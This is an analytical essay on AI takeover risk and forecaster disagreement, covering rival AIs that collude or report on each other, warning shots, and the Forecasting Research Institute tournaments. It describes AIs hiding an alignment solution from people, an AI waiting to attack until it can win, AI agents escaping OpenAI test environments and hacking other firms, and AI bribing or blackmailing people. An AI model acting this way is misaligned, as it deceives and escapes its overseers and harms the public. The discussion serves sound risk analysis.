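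The deal in *AI 2027* depends on the two AIs jointly designing a successor that will reliably honor their agreement, and then letting it replace them both. *AI 2027* says that this is impossible today but would become easy once somebody had solved the problem of aligning superintelligence. If AIs can solve it, people might learn to use the solution too. Without it, each AI would have to worry that the other would betray it once the humans were gone, and might prefer to make a deal with us. In the story, the AIs understand the solution and hide it from people, which is possible but is another thing they would have to succeed at.

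Having several rival AIs helps most if they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose three companies each have an AI with a 20% chance of being willing to act against people. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three AIs are willing is 0.8% (0.2³). If willingness depends entirely on a training method that all three companies use, that chance is 20%. AI companies use similar methods and data, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

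A friendly AI might not need to win a war if it could notice what another AI was doing and report it. Even a somewhat weaker AI might manage this. In the scenario, an AI does so in 2027, but the people in charge ignore its report. Rival AIs are therefore more promising for reporting an attack than for fighting one, provided that people listen to them.

### Would small failures give warning?

Skeptics often expect that many AIs would try something smaller and fail before one could kill everyone. A contributor to the AI newsletter AGI Friday gives the example of an AI that can carry out a plan to kill many people but doesn't foresee that we would switch it off straight afterwards. AI abilities are uneven, so such mistakes seem likely. The contributor adds that many strange incidents should arguably have counted as warnings already, but people didn't treat them that way.

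*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a skeptic, describes a race to make AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone before making AI that could conquer the planet. The essay expresses doubt that AI will necessarily become able to conquer the planet as it grows more powerful. If that doubt is justified, AIs could cause trouble for a long time without winning, and people could learn from each incident. Aviation became very safe in roughly this way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed its cause.

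Yudkowsky has long argued that this method fails for superintelligence. People can practice on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, but the first one that is strong enough may behave differently, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. A similar problem occurred in engineering in 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket went out of control about 40 seconds after launch, partly because it reused software from the slower Ariane 4. Years of successful Ariane 4 flights hadn't tested the software under the new rocket's flight conditions.

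The warnings people get may also be misleading. An AI that judges its chances well won't attack until it expects to win, so failed attempts will come mostly from AIs that judge badly. A long series of clumsy attempts would be good evidence that clumsy AIs are dangerous, but not much evidence about a patient one. Cold Takes makes a similar point about revolutions, which usually have some warning signs, though people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see that they could win together.

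An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how warnings can work in practice. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents started breaking loose within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the problem was worse than the first announcement had implied. The public therefore heard nothing for more than two months, a long time if AI is improving quickly. Still, the incident did become public, and nobody died.

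Opinion then moved quickly. Franzen cites an early September survey of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the Democratic-aligned polling firm of asking leading questions about AI. President Trump and other senior officials dismissed the concern. At a book talk in November, Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centers have so little to do with people who warn of extinction, and the audience laughed. It seems that many people are worried but don't agree that the warnings are about the same thing.

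An attacker could rehearse parts of a worldwide attack but never the whole, and governments would behave in ways it hadn't expected. This gives defenders a real chance of surviving the first serious attempt, particularly if Buterin's measures are in place by then. But even an attack that failed badly, leaving most people alive and looking for whoever was responsible, could kill a tenth of humanity.

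## How much do these objections explain the disagreement among forecasters?

All three objections appear in the reasons that participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Bridget Williams, in a summary written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another of the institute's summaries reverses the two numbers.

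Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament held by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters' records mainly cover events less than two years away.

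Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their estimates. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning, but a prize for accuracy about 2100 is hard to award. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions comes too slowly. Even humanity's survival would be very weak evidence about which forecast was better. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who had trusted a 3% forecast of extinction and a 0.38% forecast equally should favor the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

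For dates after 2030 the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses scored best. High scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

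Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction included a fall below 5,000 survivors. For a catastrophe, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

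The superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction. If Hubinger's 10% risk within a decade is spread evenly, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 4%, roughly 40,000 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction.

### What the teams wrote

Each team summarized its members' arguments. At least seven teams wrote that killing nearly everyone would be very hard or that people in remote places would survive. One called this perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, which is twice the threshold for extinction.

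Several teams also doubted that an AI would bother to look for such people. One team compared them to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because they pose little threat. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that wants the land such people live on.

One team combined the dependence and coordination objections. They argued that an AI would have to gain control of chip supply chains, mines and robot factories before it could do without people, and that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers would try to stop it in the meantime. Another team doubted that anyone could make and spread a disease that killed 10% of humanity, especially if the intended victims didn't help.

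The teams also had other reasons for low estimates. Some thought that current methods would not lead to human-level AI, or that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Their summaries show which arguments people thought of but not how much each one lowered their estimates, which is easier to judge from the numbers.

If the difficulty of killing the last survivors were the main source of disagreement, the two groups would have roughly agreed about catastrophe and disagreed about extinction. But the experts' estimate was already 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, and rose only to about 8 times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. It comes to 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, which is a small difference. (These are medians from separate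 questions, so the division is only approximate.)

The superforecasters also thought humans were more resilient to some threats than to others. They considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a tenth as likely to cause extinction. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI may have ranked highest for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

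Resilience seems to have mattered far more to their forecasts for 2030. Dividing the figures again gives only a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe by then would lead to extinction. That fits the argument that an AI would need time to build the tools to find the last survivors. Still, few people have much practice distinguishing a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000.

### If human-level AI arrives by 2070

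After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or that changed the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is below 0.38% because not everyone took part in the survey.)

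| Extinction risk from AI | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' estimate compared with superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 times |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 times |

Part of the superforecasters' doubt was therefore about timing. If almost all the risk came from futures with AGI by 2070, their first two figures would imply about a 22% chance of AGI by then (0.225 ÷ 1). But even when asked to assume AGI, they saw only a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity by 2100. Doubts about when AGI will arrive partly explain why their estimate was so low, but they explain only a little of the gap between them and the experts.

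Adding another century narrowed the gap much more. Many superforecasters apparently expected a long delay between AI that can do people's jobs and AI that can kill everyone. The dependence objection implies such a delay, though the survey can't show that it was their reason. They may also have expected a long wait between human-level AI and superintelligence, which the question didn't mention.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried forecasters

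In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views and look for evidence that might change their minds.

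The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI that spring rather than anything the skeptics had said.

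Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues attributed the disagreement to four questions:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
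- how well society will respond to the danger.

The resilience objection is that killing everyone would be difficult. The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and their answers give a rough idea of how much this objection mattered.

| By 2100 | Skeptics | Worried group | Worried group's figure compared with skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
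| AI kills over 60% of people | 1% | 32% | 32 times |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 times |
| Implied chance that killing over 60% leads to an existential catastrophe | 12% | 63% | 5 times |

Disagreement about resilience accounts for roughly a fivefold difference here. A skeptic in this study would expect humanity to recover from seven out of eight such disasters, while a worried participant would expect it to recover from about three. But the two sides differed 32-fold on how likely such a disaster was. The dependence and coordination objections could explain some of that gap, as could disagreement about what goals AI will have.

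Estimates for different causes of extinction suggest that much of the disagreement is about what goals AI will have. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally, the worried group's median was 12% and the other group's was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. Remote islanders would be hard to reach in both cases, so resilience alone can't explain why the groups disagreed so much more about an AI acting on its own. However, the worried group may have been imagining a much more capable attacker in that case.

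### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers suggested about 250 events before 2030 that might bring the two sides closer, and the researchers turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions. One was whether people would come to expect the development of weapons or other technology capable of causing extinction. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was 0.75% if so and 0.19% if not. The worried group's was 25% either way. Evidence about how an AI could kill everyone would therefore matter a good deal to the skeptics but would hardly matter to the worried group, who already assumed that a superintelligence would find a way.

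The prospect of better robots changed skeptics' estimates less than the dependence objection would suggest. If a robot could assemble a complicated model car by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate would be 0.20%, compared with 0.12% if it couldn't. Assembling a model car is much easier than running a chip factory, so the question may have been a poor test of the objection. One skeptic, who had seen how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted most extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics". A worried participant answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing physical work.

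The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 and obtained resources did part of what the question describes, so a 1% chance of such a finding now looks too low. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering the question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of forecasters.

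### Why they agreed more about the next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

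The skeptics expected such a long wait because they thought some important tasks would still need people, physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. These obstacles could take a long time to overcome, but most need not last forever, so the skeptics' estimates of harm rise over longer periods.

The researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in life satisfaction.

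| Chance of at least one bad outcome from AI | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The worried group places most of the risk in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the next thousand years. The wider definition also narrowed the gap between the groups, because population or well-being can collapse even if people survive in remote places. The skeptics even gave a higher estimate than the worried group, 4% against 2%, for a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI.

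Several skeptics considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Many of these skeptics therefore disagree with risk advocates about the odds but do not think the danger can be ignored.

### How well did they predict AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and experts had given it 24.6%. The least accurate forecasts were for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters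 had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

Across all subjects, the groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People who made accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The record so far therefore gives little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

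By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in some physical technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. This pattern of underestimating software and overestimating new industrial equipment fits the skeptics' view of the physical world, although two expensive climate technologies are weak evidence about robot factories.

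The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't show that they were wrong about resilience. An AI can get better at mathematics without getting better at finding people in remote places. Their figures for 2030 also suggest that faster progress alone would not have made them very worried. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the organizers had chosen as judge, would say by 2030 that AGI existed. If all of their one-in-a-million risk of extinction by 2030 came from that 1%, the risk given AGI by then would be 1 in 10,000. Raising the chance of AGI to 50% and changing nothing else would make the overall risk 1 in 20,000.

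The dependence objection is more exposed to this kind of mistake. Someone who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics might also underestimate how quickly it will learn to control robots or run factories. Superforecasters who relied on that objection could reasonably raise their estimates for the next few decades by more than this arithmetic suggests.

Superforecasters now expect AI to be more important than they did in the summer of 2025. Back then, their most common answer was that AI would rank by 2040 as a technology of the decade, like credit cards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by April and May 2026 their most common answer was a technology of the century, like electricity. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the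 experts did.

Both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. If it arrives this century, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by those dates. The survey came before METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, and the panel may well give earlier dates next time. But this definition of AGI excludes physical work, so even an early arrival would not mean that AI could manage without people.

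### Who took part, and how hard they tried

The tournament's experts may not have been typical of people who work on AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten. But McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants. The organizers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world.

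The way a question is asked can greatly change estimates of very small risks. When the organizers surveyed members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. This 750,000-fold difference is far larger than any gap between the experts and superforecasters. People used to working with probabilities are probably less affected by the answer format, but nobody ran the same test on them. The tournament's reading material also listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%, which might have drawn the experts toward similar numbers.

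Some participants complained about lazy answers. One forecaster reportedly predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born, and others gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Careless answers could noticeably change the median only if there were many of them. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and could not get many superforecasters to look closely at why recent AI progress might be more than hype.

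The smaller study addressed much of this. Its organizers picked skeptics who had given good reasons in the tournament, had them read the main arguments for AI risk, and arranged for them to question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. After a median of 80 hours' work, the skeptics' estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.
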